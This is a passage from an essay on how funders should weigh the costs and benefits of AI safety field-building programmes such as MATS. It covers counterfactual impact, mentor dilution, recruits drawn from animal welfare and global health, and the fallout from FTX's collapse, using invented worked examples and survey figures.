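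The total is also a poor predictor of the next grant's effect. Bergal expects future acceleration to be much smaller than any in the past, because so many other people now put money and effort into AI. This seems right for an ordinary recruit but less certain for a founder. Suppose a fellowship has 600 alumni, of whom 480 work in safety and 96 would not have done so without it. One alumnus starts an AI company with 1,000 capabilities researchers, 900 of whom would have done similar work elsewhere. The other 100 cancel about a tenth of the fellowship's benefit if one safety researcher offsets 10 capabilities researchers, and all of it if one offsets only one. A survey with replies from 100 alumni would probably miss the founder.

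A funder can also try to get the benefits of field-building without helping AI companies. Habryka's main complaint about field-building is that some of it undermines what the rest has achieved, so that some programmes are predictably very good and others predictably very bad. He said he had no one-sentence test for telling them apart, but offered a rough guide. He is suspicious of programmes that mostly send people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power. He prefers programmes that put people where their main incentive is to help others accurately understand what is happening. By that standard, a company's own fellowship looks worse than a course for policymakers, even if all the fellows' papers are about safety.

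## How growth changes the community

Most founders who come out of AI safety fellowships start something much smaller than an AI company. When MATS advertised its ninth programme, it said that 10% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 had co-founded AI safety or security start-ups that were still active, including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Leap Labs. When Kidd appealed for donations, he said that 10% had founded "AI safety orgs or teams", which would include a new team inside an existing institute, while the advertisement's definition would not. There are also fewer organisations than founders. If each start-up had two or three founders from MATS, the 10 founders among every 100 alumni would produce three to five start-ups.

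Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't have happened without MATS, which is the kind of counterfactual claim an evaluator needs. Jesse Hoogland, who runs Timaeus, called the programme his "number one recommendation" for people considering AI safety work, but that leaves open whether Timaeus would exist without MATS. Both remarks come from a recruiting post by MATS, which was unlikely to quote a founder who would have succeeded without the programme. Hobbhahn had done safety research on a Long-Term Future Fund grant before he joined MATS. If Apollo needed both the grant and MATS, the funder of each can truthfully say that Apollo wouldn't exist without them, and adding up their claims counts Apollo twice.

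Founders create jobs for people who never attended the programme, and some train the next cohort, as Hobbhahn now does at MATS. But new organisations also draw on scarce resources, including grantmakers' time. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of three years of writing about hiring, cites an estimate that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. Each new start-up gives them another application to review. Founders can also do harm directly. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* thought the field's central examples of founders were the people behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and concluded that working in the area at all is "super high variance".

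### More trainees than jobs

In 2023, critics argued that programmes like MATS were training more researchers than the field could employ, adding to excitement about AI, and bringing in people who were naive or too deferential. MATS called these concerns real and important and responded to each.

The programme expected the field to grow and offer more jobs. Three of its alumni had already started teams or organisations that were hiring, and it thought rising interest in AI would bring more employers and funders. It also counted alumni who returned to universities or industry as successes if they did more safety-related work there or gained skills that would get them hired later.

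The field grew, but so did the number of trainees. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the whole field in 2025. If 80% of them found new safety jobs, the share MATS reports for its own alumni, the field would have to create 1,600 to 2,000 jobs in a year. Fewer jobs would be needed because some fellows will return to a degree or job they already have, and some will attend two programmes and be counted twice. Even so, the 80% rate seems unlikely to hold for every fellowship.

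The jobs that do exist are mostly for experienced people. On 17 June 2026, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) listed 69 open roles at eight safety organisations. Only 6%, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The count leaves out AI companies, most small organisations and any job that an employer fills through personal contacts, so the true number of junior openings is much higher than four. But MATS found a similar preference for experience when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Even organisations with money to hire often had nobody to supervise a junior researcher, so they looked for people who could work alone from the start.

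Some fellows go on to another fellowship instead of a job. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Christopher Clay, covers 647 fellows from nine programmes, of whom 72 (11.1%) had done another fellowship afterwards. The rate was 6.9% for MATS, but about 20% for Talos and for ERA, another research fellowship. These figures are probably too low, because the data include people who were still in their first programme. Someone changing careers may need six months of training instead of three, so a second fellowship isn't necessarily a sign of failure. A programme could check by asking returning fellows whether they had looked for a job and failed to get one.

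Rejected applicants also lose time. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant for a 2026 place reports spending 22 hours on the process, including four on the general application, and getting no offer. If each of the 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 spent only those four hours, they spent 8,800 hours in total, more than four years of full-time work.

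Not all of that time is wasted, since the same applicant reused answers from the MATS form elsewhere. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* adds that an individual's chances may be well above average. This is useful advice for a strong applicant, but it doesn't reduce the total time lost to unsuccessful applications, because the number of places stays the same however many people apply. Programmes can waste less of rejected applicants' time by telling those who nearly got in that they were close, and where else to apply. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* offers template letters for this.

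### Hype, deference and dilution

When addressing hype, MATS mostly discussed how it tries to keep its fellows out of capabilities work, partly by advertising within the AI safety community. It also said it had just broadened its advertising to Twitter and to Rob Miles's AI safety channels on YouTube and TikTok. This advertising is unlikely to have added noticeably to the excitement about AI in the months after ChatGPT's release, and it would matter even less now, though nobody seems to have measured the effect.

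MATS took concrete steps to discourage fellows from deferring to their mentors. A month into the programme, fellows had to submit a plan explaining which danger they were working on and how their project would reduce it. It housed fellows with people who had different mentors, and told them to "download but don't defer" when learning a mentor's views. Several fellows changed mentors when their interests diverged.

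Some of these safeguards have since weakened. In a 2024 report for MATS, yams, Jones and colleagues wrote that fellows got less out of seminars and introductory discussion groups when they had to attend. MATS made these sessions optional, and attendance fell during each programme as fellows focused more on research. Making the sessions optional was a sensible response to what fellows wanted, but it gave them fewer chances to examine one another's assumptions.

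In 2025, a critic claimed that half of the fellows finishing MATS couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. MATS's director disagreed, saying that mentor ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved steadily. The two claims are about different abilities. Fellows could have become better at running experiments and worse at explaining their purpose. The director himself said that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy, which he considered an improvement because it is what most mentors want.

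The shortage of jobs probably makes deference worse. In the late-2025 interviews, employers said they relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a researcher they trusted. A fellow who needs that recommendation has a good reason not to tell her mentor that his whole approach is mistaken.

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd responds to the more general worry that growth lowers research quality. He argues that most smart people don't work on AI safety, so newcomers needn't be worse than existing researchers, and he expects total impact to rise even if the average falls. Suppose 100 researchers produce 10 units of value each, and 100 newcomers produce 6 each. The average falls from 10 to 8, but the total rises from 1,000 to 1,600. A lower average therefore doesn't show that growth did harm. The newcomers would do net harm only if their arrival cut the original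 researchers' output by more than 60%.

### Ten more fellows, the same mentors

New people can hinder others most directly by taking up mentors' time. Suppose a fellowship has 20 fellows, each of whom gets an hour a week with a mentor and produces 10 units of value. If the programme admits ten more fellows without adding mentor time, everyone gets 40 minutes a week. The benefit of the expansion then depends on how much value each fellow can produce with 40 minutes of mentoring.

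| Output per fellow with 40 minutes | Produced by the ten newcomers | Lost by the original 20 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90 | 20 | +70 |
| 8 | 80 | 40 | +40 |
| 6 | 60 | 80 | −20 |

The programme's total output stays the same if each fellow produces about 6.7 units, which happens when losing a third of their mentoring reduces each fellow's output by a third. In the bottom row, every newcomer does useful research, but the programme produces less in total than it did before expanding. An evaluator who counted only the newcomers' research would credit the expansion with 60 units.

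It is unclear how short of mentors the field is. *Industrializing a small field* summarises an argument by Boyd Kane that fellowships reject over 95% of qualified applicants because mentoring doesn't scale. MATS rejects about 95% of all its applicants, so Kane's figure can be right for MATS only if nearly all of them are qualified. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that they run out of applicants they want before they run out of mentors. MATS also accepted only 27% of the mentors who applied for its winter 2026 programme, so it could have more mentors if it lowered its standards. The field seems to be short of very good mentors, and of people who can supervise juniors once those juniors have jobs.

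Growth can also ease the shortage later, if some newcomers become supervisors. In the discussion of the 2024 report, one author estimated that a manager makes room for five to ten more researchers and deserves credit for about half of their work. The net loss in the bottom row of the table is 20 units, which is what two fellows used to produce in one programme. If one of the ten newcomers later managed five researchers whom nobody could otherwise have hired, she would offset this loss in about the length of one programme.

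However, few programmes train such people. Research fellowships select for research ability, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes research managers and senior operations staff as especially hard to find. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, when it also began running three cohorts a year. According to BlueDot Stories, a podcast, MATS has grown from 15 fellows to 175 and plans to grow tenfold again. In summer 2026, it had about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. At that ratio, 1,750 fellows would need over 1,400 mentors, more people than worked in the field in 2025. Each mentor would have to take many more fellows, or people with little experience of AI safety would have to do much of the mentoring.

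### Why Lightcone closed its offices

In March 2023, Lightcone, which Oliver Habryka runs, closed a shared office in Berkeley partly because its organisers had come to doubt that growth was good. The office had been open since August 2021, and 500 to 600 people had used it. Rent, food and staff cost roughly $1.4 million a year.

Habryka wrote in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that the office was worth having only if the community around it was roughly on track to solve the most important problems. He had doubted for some time that it was, and the collapse of FTX made him doubt it more. He could no longer justify projects that "pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate the things around us".

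Some complaints were about how growth had changed the community. One office user often couldn't tell whether newcomers were interested in a piece of research or were working out what got rewarded. Habryka had given in to pressure to keep out people who were interesting but awkward. He also knew promising researchers who found they thought better away from Berkeley.

These are the impressions of a few insiders, who also had other reasons to close. Running two sites was distracting, and Habryka suspected that he partly disliked seeing his social circle become more professional. His colleague Ben Pace interviewed 16 people who worked there and became more hopeful because he learned of benefits he hadn't known about. In the same year, Open Philanthropy chose to fund Constellation's office nearby. Well-informed people evidently disagreed about whether this kind of growth was good.

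Lightcone still brings people together at its later venue, Lighthaven, which mostly charges for its services and hosts events. Lighthaven has 10 to 20 permanent residents, whereas over 100 people had more or less permanent access to the old office. The problem Habryka identified applies to any grant for shared infrastructure. If an office makes everybody in it 10% more effective, it adds 10% to whatever they are doing, including the harm, so a funder needs to assess what those people do to evaluate the office.

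### Will AI systems outpace the newcomers?

A commenter on Bergal's essay, who expected AI to outperform top human experts in 2028, guessed that half of the coming year's recruits will never catch up with AI systems at research. The commenter would already put less effort into introductory programmes.

One reply was that very little of the good done by AI safety people comes from their research, and most comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI and what they could do about it. The commenter agreed that the argument was much weaker for policy and communications, but thought that newcomers who can't contribute to research would struggle to find mentors, because mentors would gain nothing from working with them. Another reply was that newcomers can use AI systems to fill gaps in their knowledge, so they don't need five years of experience to be useful.

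The late-2025 interviews support the commenter's worry about junior engineers. Experienced engineers got more out of AI tools because they noticed when the code was badly designed, while juniors tended to accept it and someone had to rewrite it later. Employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. This suggests that newcomers will be useful for less time than a funder might have assumed in 2023, though it doesn't show that half of them will be left behind.

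Training people for jobs that change this fast is also difficult. In 2024, yams and colleagues found that most employers wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda, and advised MATS to favour them. Few employers wanted people whose strength was devising new agendas, and the field seemed to be attracting too many inexperienced people of this kind. By late 2025, most of the technical organisations interviewed expected people who could devise agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the experiments. According to a reply to a reader's question, MATS hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up.

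Expecting rapid AI progress used to be an argument for growing quickly. In 2023, MATS said that slower, more careful growth would make sense if dangerous AI were a long way off, but it thought time was short and wanted as many people as it could sensibly train to work in parallel. Now the same expectation is also an argument against some recruitment. If a mentor can get more done by directing AI agents than by supervising a beginner, training each beginner displaces more work than before, and the beginner has less time to make up for it.

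### What funders record

Programmes and funders mostly record the effects that are easy to attribute to somebody. MATS reports how many of its alumni co-found organisations, and asks them in surveys whether they have published papers or received funding. Coefficient surveys people about what influenced their careers, which picks up some of the recruiting that alumni do. Even the benefits are poorly measured. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid data on how many AI safety organisations start each year or how many survive, and its figure for new ones, in the low tens, was only a guess.

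On the negative side, Clay's count of repeat fellowships came from a volunteer project, and the 22-hour figure comes from one applicant's blog. There seem to be no published estimates of how much mentoring existing fellows lose when a programme expands, or of changes in how well people in the field reason.

The loss of mentoring would be the easiest of these to estimate. MATS already collects mentors' ratings of their fellows. When it expands, some mentors take an extra fellow and others don't, so MATS could compare how the other fellows' ratings change in the two groups. Mentors who take an extra fellow may differ from those who don't, and they may also judge fellows less strictly, so independent reviewers should rate some of the research as well. If the other fellows do just as well, a funder can reasonably ignore the effect.

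## People drawn from academia and other causes

Mentors' ratings would not show what newcomers gave up to join a programme. When Ruth, the invented outbreak modeller, moved into AI safety, her opportunity cost was the work she would have done in public health, minus whatever her replacement does. The relevant alternative when evaluating a grant is the job she would actually have had, which may not be the most useful one open to her.

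The Center for AI Safety's 2023 models subtract only the safety research a participant would have done without the programme. They subtract nothing for an epidemiologist or a trader, who would have done none. Recruiting a student who was already moving towards safety counts for less, because he would have done more of that research anyway. The method therefore favours recruiting outsiders and leaves out the value of the work they give up.

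### What recruits leave behind

Many recruits were heading for ordinary industry jobs. Neel Nanda, for example, nearly joined a trading firm. The employer can usually hire somebody similar, so the world loses little. The main exception is a person who would have given away much of his pay. If a trader would have donated $100,000 a year to malaria charities, the charities lose that money when he takes a research stipend instead, and his replacement at the firm probably won't donate as much.

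Doctoral students and academics are harder to value. A university can fill a vacant place, though perhaps not with someone who would pursue the same idea. A professor who leaves also stops training students. The Center for AI Safety counted one professor as worth ten research scientists to AI safety. If a similar ratio holds in epidemiology, public health loses about as much when one professor is recruited as when ten research scientists are. The loss is smaller if the professor keeps her post and only changes her topic. It is close to zero for a student who was about to leave research for a software job.

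In 2024, yams and colleagues interviewed people in AI safety and found that the experimenters employers most wanted had almost always proved themselves in another field first. They also asked how much the wider job market values each type of researcher. This is close to asking about opportunity cost, but they used the answers to judge where AI safety could find recruits. They thought that people who devise new research directions were extremely valuable in any field, though few safety organisations wanted to hire them. Recruiting a promising but unproven person of this kind could therefore be a large loss to another field and do little for safety.

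The good lost per person who moves into AI safety is probably greatest for staff of global health and animal charities, because their jobs exist to do good. The loss also depends on who, if anyone, replaces them. A charity can advertise a vacant post, but there is no post to advertise when someone goes into AI safety instead of founding a charity.

When recruits would otherwise have gone into capabilities work, diverting them is an added benefit. At an offset ratio of 10, keeping someone out of a pretraining team adds a tenth to the value of their safety work, before accounting for the person the company hires instead. A programme could learn a lot about its mix of recruits by asking applicants what they will do if it turns them down, and whether they already have an offer.

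### Preferences have moved, but have people?

The best long-run evidence is about what effective altruists think rather than where they work. *Have EA priorities changed over time* compares the same people's answers in 2015 and 2017. Twenty-nine more people moved towards AI than away from it, while global poverty lost a net eight. The published percentages imply a sample of about 184, of whom 17 stopped rating poverty a top or near-top cause and nine started to. Most of AI's gain can't have come from poverty, since people could rate several causes highly.

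A later survey, reported in Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization*, found bigger changes. In it, 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Of those, 57% (about 24% of all respondents) had moved away from global poverty, and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. That category includes pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, and people who change their main cause don't necessarily change jobs.

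By 2024, AI risk had caught up with global health as a priority. Julie Pedersen and David Moss report in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* that 35% of respondents called AI a top priority and 30% global health. Animal welfare was the only other cause to have risen in priority since 2022. If interest in AI were simply displacing interest in animals, animal welfare should have fallen.

Moss privately shared job figures from the same survey with a fundraiser for animal charities. Among respondents who worked for effective altruist organisations or did direct work, 42% said their work involved AI risk, compared with 19% for global health and 18% for animal welfare. Respondents could name several causes. These figures are for one year, so they don't show whether anyone moved between causes.

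They also miss most people who work in animal advocacy. A commenter on *How are resources in EA allocated across issues* guessed that under 10% of employees at some of the larger animal advocacy groups follow effective altruism beyond its animal content, and that far fewer fill in the survey. If so, the rest probably seldom hear from AI safety recruiters, and any losses to AI safety would come mainly from the small group who do follow effective altruism more broadly.

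Academics are visibly leaving universities for AI companies across AI in general, not only in safety. The companies offer high pay and a lot of computing power, which would attract academics even if no safety fellowship existed. To attribute any of these departures to a fellowship, an evaluator would need to know how many of the researchers who left had attended one and how many of those would otherwise have stayed. The alumni surveys don't provide either number. If MATS is right that most of its participants would have worked in AI anyway, its contribution to these departures is small.

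### 80,000 Hours turns towards AI

The clearest deliberate change came from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would put its new effort into helping people work on AGI. It would keep its old articles online and continue to list other jobs, but with a higher bar, and it would do little or no research on careers in other causes. It acknowledged that those causes "will be more neglected" as a result. It also said that not everyone trying to have the most impact should work on AI.

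80,000 Hours influences many careers, and it used to lead people into other causes too. In an older survey, 28.6% of the people who had come to effective altruism through 80,000 Hours gave global poverty the highest rating, compared with 28.7% of all respondents. If its new readers go overwhelmingly into AI, global health will lose future applicants rather than current staff, a loss that is easy to overlook because nobody resigns.

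The practical change may be smaller than the announcement suggests. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, and its advisers already prioritised people interested in AI. It also pointed readers to Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, careers organisations that cover other causes.

80,000 Hours' narrower focus could also mean fewer recruits for AI safety. When it announced the change on a forum, a commenter who works on AI full-time objected that about 30% of effective altruists say they wouldn't have got involved if the movement hadn't focused on their top cause. Some of those people presumably switched to AI later. A staff member conceded that the change could be a mistake, for instance if it failed to appeal to part of the audience or amounted to "eating the seed corn".

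Some of the people whose careers Bergal describes were interested in other causes before AI safety. Aric Floyd, who now presents videos about AI, started by searching online for the most effective charities and found GiveWell, which mostly recommends global health charities. Ryan Kidd of MATS started with climate activism. Most of the people she describes got involved as students. They aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that AI safety draws more people who might have entered other causes than people who already worked in them.

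### Are other causes short of people?

No animal or global health organisation seems to have published a count of staff or applicants lost to AI safety. Much of what they publish suggests that they have lacked jobs or money more than people. Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work in the movement, describes impactful openings as "critically limited". According to *Talent, value alignment, and scaling the animal movement*, many animal groups report far more qualified applicants than posts, especially for generalist, operations and research roles, although there are gaps in policy and technical work. A group that loses a generalist to AI safety therefore loses only the difference in value between that person and the next applicant.

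*The current limiting factor for new charities* (Joey, 2024), written on behalf of Ambitious Impact, which trains people to start charities, says that early-stage funding had replaced founder talent as the main limit. Joey later told a reader that he wouldn't claim the programme had literally turned away founders who met its criteria. More recently, Charity Entrepreneurship reported on a recruitment page that it had a particularly high number of top applicants who wanted to found animal charities, and that grantmakers were offering more money. A recruitment page has to sound encouraging, but such a claim would be surprising if there were a serious drain of founders to AI safety.

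There is some evidence on the other side. Ambitious Impact's chief executive said in a public Q&A that charities worry too much about funding and too little about talent. Even when a job attracts many qualified applicants, the best may be better than the tenth. And if animal charities now have more money, a shortage of talented people may again limit what they can do.

*The state of the AIxAnimals field* comes closest to a complaint. It says that the animal movement has almost no technical talent, while many people in AI safety care deeply about animals. Some of those people would never have considered a job in animal welfare, but the movement lacks machine-learning engineers who care about animals, and AI safety can offer them more jobs. Someone else in the discussion of animal funding had a hunch that people increasingly gain experience in animal advocacy and then move to causes with more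 money. Animal charities could test this by asking departing staff where they are going.

### Why should a public health worker switch?

The reader of Bergal's essay who asked what is lost when people switch gave the examples of public health and a decade spent feeding homeless people. The reader thought it strange to ignore what people are already good at.

The person who replied that AI safety needs many kinds of skill also said that Kairos had tried to word its decision emails to encourage people whose strengths lay elsewhere to consider other options, without discouraging talented people who might read too much into a rejection. The person who mentioned the two doctors from public health called the situation an emergency and thought that many people, though not everyone, should drop what they are doing.

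The two doctors show that such a move can succeed. Whether it was worthwhile also depends on what they would have achieved in public health, and on how many other doctors switched and achieved little. If a doctor gives up her job and never finds one in AI safety, public health loses her work for no benefit. An emergency in AI safety would make the new job more valuable, but her work in public health would still be worth as much as before.

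Some people argue that AI makes people's previous work less valuable. If advanced AI will soon cure diseases or kill everyone, there may be little point in building a health system for 2050. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* disputes that this is a general reason to dismiss other causes. A critic replied that the more important argument is that AI is very important, so work that makes it go better should take priority.

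If AI will make Ruth's outbreak models obsolete in eight years, the evaluator should count eight years of work in her old job instead of thirty. But the models would still save lives during those eight years, and her career in AI safety may be just as short.

### Two moral weightings

Lena, another invented recruit, negotiates with supermarkets for an animal charity, and each year her work gets 100,000 hens out of cages. She moves to a safety organisation, where a year of her work lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one in 640 million. If the 8 billion people alive would otherwise live another 40 years on average, that reduction saves an expected 500 years of human life.

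To compare the jobs, an evaluator has to decide how much a hen's year outside a cage is worth. One evaluator values it at a thousandth of a year of human life, and another at a fiftieth.

| Value of one hen's improved year | Old job's value per year | Net value of the move, with no replacement | Net value if her replacement does 80% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 human years | 100 | +400 | +480 |
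| 0.02 human years | 2,000 | −1,500 | +100 |

If nobody replaces Lena, the move does net harm once a hen's year is worth more than 0.005 human years. With the replacement, the threshold rises to 0.025. The two evaluators' values for a hen's year differ by a factor of 20, but they both approve of the move if the charity can fill the post well.

The value of the new job is even less certain. If a year of Lena's safety work lowers the risk by one in a million, it is worth 320,000 years of human life. A hen's improved year would then have to be worth more than three human years for the move to do harm. People who talk of an emergency are probably thinking of something closer to this figure. If all 1,100 people in the field achieved it, they would together lower the risk by about 0.1 percentage points a year. That is a modest claim about the whole field, but it is a stronger claim that an additional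 recruit would lower the risk by one in a million each year.

Counting future generations would raise the value of the new job further. In the forum discussion of the 80,000 Hours announcement, one commenter argued that people should rank extinction risk above other causes only if they give weight to the long-term future, because animal charities and probably the best health charities do more good per dollar in the near term. Another commenter doubted that the health charities do more good, since preventing extinction would save so many people already alive. Their disagreement is partly about facts, because anyone who accepts the one-in-a-million figure can approve of Lena's move without counting future people.

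### Who should count the cost

Bergal's team is responsible for increasing the amount of talent working to prevent global catastrophes, so under its remit Lena's move counts as a gain regardless of the effect on the hens.

Funders have sensible reasons to work this way. Someone more senior has already divided the money between causes, and a grantmaker who reopened that question for every application would get little done. AI specialists have no particular expertise in animal welfare or malaria, and comparing causes would require them to choose moral weights that their own colleagues disagree about. Applicants can also judge for themselves what their present work is worth. A comment on *Doing prioritization better* notes that people increasingly look for the best project within one cause, for example because their institution has reserved its funds for that cause.

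But dividing money between causes doesn't decide how to divide people. If a foundation gives its AI team $1 million, it has decided that its other causes can do without that money. If the AI team then funds fellowships that attract staff whose work was worth $300,000 to those causes, they lose $1.3 million in total, and nobody decided that they should lose the extra $300,000. Someone has to count that loss, even if it shouldn't be the AI team. 80,000 Hours says it made its change from a "cause-impartial" point of view, but its announcement contains no estimate of what other causes will lose.

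Coefficient could make such an estimate because it also funds farm animal welfare and global health. Its animal welfare staff could say how large a donation they would give up to get back each person who has left for AI safety, much as advisers did when recommending people for the 2020 survey. As a rough guide, one reading of an older survey suggests that animal charities would rather have one more excellent applicant for their hardest-to-fill posts than an extra $25,000 a year.

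Losing such a person would cost the charity $250,000 over ten years, about 13 times the stipend of a MATS fellow. If two in every 100 fellows were such people, the average cost would be $5,000 per fellow, which is too small to change most decisions about a technical fellowship. If a programme drew half its participants from such posts, the average cost would be $125,000 per participant, and the funder should count it before approving the grant.

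## How scandals spread to funded projects

A scandal can damage dozens of organisations in a week, including some that had no part in it. The main example is the collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud. FTX had been paying for AI safety projects through its charitable arm, the Future Fund, and many people had expected it to become one of the largest donors to effective altruism.

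### How the damage travels

Suppose an organiser of a student retreat harasses a participant. This embarrasses the foundation that paid for the retreat, and people may become warier of its other grantees. If the retreat advertised itself as part of effective altruism, the scandal also reflects badly on everyone else who uses the name. Any other organisation that employs the organiser may have to reassure its applicants, as may a fellowship that rents the same venue the following month.

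AI safety is a small field, so these connections are common. Lightcone Infrastructure's Oliver Habryka spent 10 to 20% of his time over five years helping manage the Long-Term Future Fund. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone's fundraising appeal from late 2024, he also estimates that about half of the people who recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund have had to recuse themselves when Lightcone applied. Many of them are friends of Lightcone's staff.

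When a company goes bankrupt, the people winding it up can also make legal claims against charities to recover its donations and repay creditors, even if a charity did nothing wrong and has already spent the money. Charities that received the money through another charity can face claims too. GiveWell received $1.5 million of FTX's money through another charity and, in May 2022, passed it on to the charities it recommends. Two years later, GiveWell returned $625,000 to the FTX estate. This protected those charities from claims against them.

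In the retreat example, a project harms its funder and peers, whereas FTX was a donor that harmed the projects it had paid for. If a project might lose money because another of its donors collapses, it will probably achieve less, so an evaluator should expect a smaller direct effect from the grant. If the project might disgrace other organisations, their losses are an indirect effect, which the evaluator should subtract from whatever the project achieves.

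### Who had to repay FTX

The largest repayment by a charity connected with AI safety came from Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects. According to *EV updates*, its British and American charities together paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. A commenter in the forum thread *habryka's quick takes* looked up the purpose of the American charity's share and found that most was meant for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, a grantmaker. About $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship for high-school students, and about $750,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund.

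The money didn't come out of these projects' ordinary donations. Effective Ventures says all of it came either from FTX originally or from donors who knew what it was for and agreed. This protected the projects, but the donors' share could have paid for something else.

Lightcone returned about half of what it had received from FTX and spent another 15% on legal fees, and Habryka spent most of his energy for a year on the case. Jaan Tallinn and SFC, an organisation linked to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, put $1.7 million towards the settlement. In return, Tallinn expects to pay only half of what the fund recommends for Lightcone until he has withheld $1.29 million.

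The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) returned all its FTX funds. The FTX estate looked into $6.5 million in payments to an AI safety group, according to a headline in the notes to Jacob Haimes's interview with Ryan Kidd on the podcast *Into AI Safety*. An inquiry like this doesn't imply that the recipient did anything wrong. Kidd said that MATS never took money from FTX.

| Recipient | Received from FTX | Outcome |
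|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million in 2022 | Repaid an equal amount |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Amount not given in its appeal | Returned about half and spent a further 15% on legal fees |
| BERI | Amount not given | Returned everything |
| GiveWell (not an AI safety organisation) | $1.5 million, through another charity | Returned $625,000 |
| MATS | Nothing | Nothing to repay |

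For small grantees, whether to return FTX money was often more a moral question than a legal one. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* is by someone who received $33,000 and still had about a fifth of it. The author believed the legal duty to repay had expired in 2024 but thought keeping stolen money would be indefensible, since large-scale philanthropy depends on an economy in which people can trust one another. The estate didn't answer an offer to return the money, so the author planned to give it to Feeding America, a hunger charity.

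Repaying the estate helped FTX's customers less directly than donors might assume. Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024) reports that most customers were likely to receive 118% of their claims. But by then they had waited 18 months, and some had sold their claims to hedge funds and other investors for a few cents on the dollar. Buyers who had offered 10% of a claim's value after the collapse were offering 101% by May 2024. Anyone who sold at the lowest prices had permanently lost most of their money, and a charity's repayment went partly to the buyer. Charities that settled in 2023 couldn't have foreseen this outcome, and it wouldn't have been a good reason to keep the money.

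### Lost money and lost reputation

When a donor collapses in disgrace, a project it funded can lose expected grants, have to repay old ones, and find that other people no longer want to be associated with it. Only the last is a loss of reputation. A fellowship could close because it relied on FTX's money without anyone thinking worse of it.

Habryka's account can be used to separate the three roughly for Lightcone. He treats FTX, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as each having provided a third of its funding in 2022. FTX's third disappeared with the company. He attributes the loss of Open Philanthropy's third to concerns about reputation. Half of the remaining third will go towards the settlement for some time. On this reckoning, Lightcone lost as much from damage to reputation as from the loss of FTX as a donor, and twice as much as from the repayment. Its budget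 fell from $8 million a year to $3 million, even with gifts of $1 million each from two individuals in 2023.

Probably few other projects lost money in these proportions. MATS had no FTX grants to lose, and Open Philanthropy kept increasing its support. Kidd told Haimes that MATS was one of the few field-building projects from the summer of 2022 to survive. He credited this partly to its policies on staff and community health, but more to choosing mentors with help from the same experts Open Philanthropy consulted. Kidd is not a neutral judge of his own programme's success, but his explanation shows how much a project's survival could depend on the one large funder that remained.

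A funder can also expose a project to losses without giving it money. FTX did not fund Lightcone's Lighthaven venue, but it encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. Lightcone bought a hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it, without planning for it to break even. The venue earned more than expected, but if it hadn't, an evaluator looking only at FTX's grants would have missed the loss.

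### Attitudes inside the movement

Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, the largest survey on the subject, covers 1,312 people in effective altruism who replied in December 2022. On average, their satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being before FTX collapsed. Of the respondents, 31% had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with the movement publicly. Only 25% said the crisis had given them concerns about its principles, while 58% had concerns about its central organisations.

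People who are very dissatisfied with a community tend to leave it and stop answering its surveys, so most scores fall in a narrow range at the top, where a drop of half a point is larger than it sounds. Among 951 respondents who gave both scores, satisfaction fell for 43%, rose for 4% and didn't change for the rest. Two-thirds of those who became less satisfied moved by only one point.

*Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports a follow-up survey of 398 people a year later. Average satisfaction had not recovered. It was 6.77, compared with 6.99 shortly after the collapse. Yet respondents remembered being less satisfied at the end of 2022 than they were at the time of the follow-up. Either they remembered wrongly, or satisfaction kept falling into 2023 as more details came out and then partly recovered. Thirty-one per cent had stopped using the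 name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects, and 4% had stopped working on any of its projects.

The follow-up also asked why people were dissatisfied. Of the 304 who gave reasons, 13% named FTX as a very important one. About 4% named OpenAI, whose board had been in a public dispute weeks earlier, and 3% named scandals involving harassment. Fewer than 1% named Wytham Abbey, a country house whose purchase had attracted ridicule. About as many respondents complained about which causes the movement favoured as about all scandals combined. An evaluator who attributes all of the later dissatisfaction to FTX will therefore overestimate its effect.

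Neither survey is specifically about AI safety. In 2022, Rethink Priorities found that respondents who gave more priority to AI and other long-term risks were less concerned about every aspect of the crisis it asked about, so the effect on people in AI safety was probably smaller than the averages suggest. But people who had already left the movement were unlikely to answer, so the true averages may be worse.

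### Attitudes outside it, and what people did

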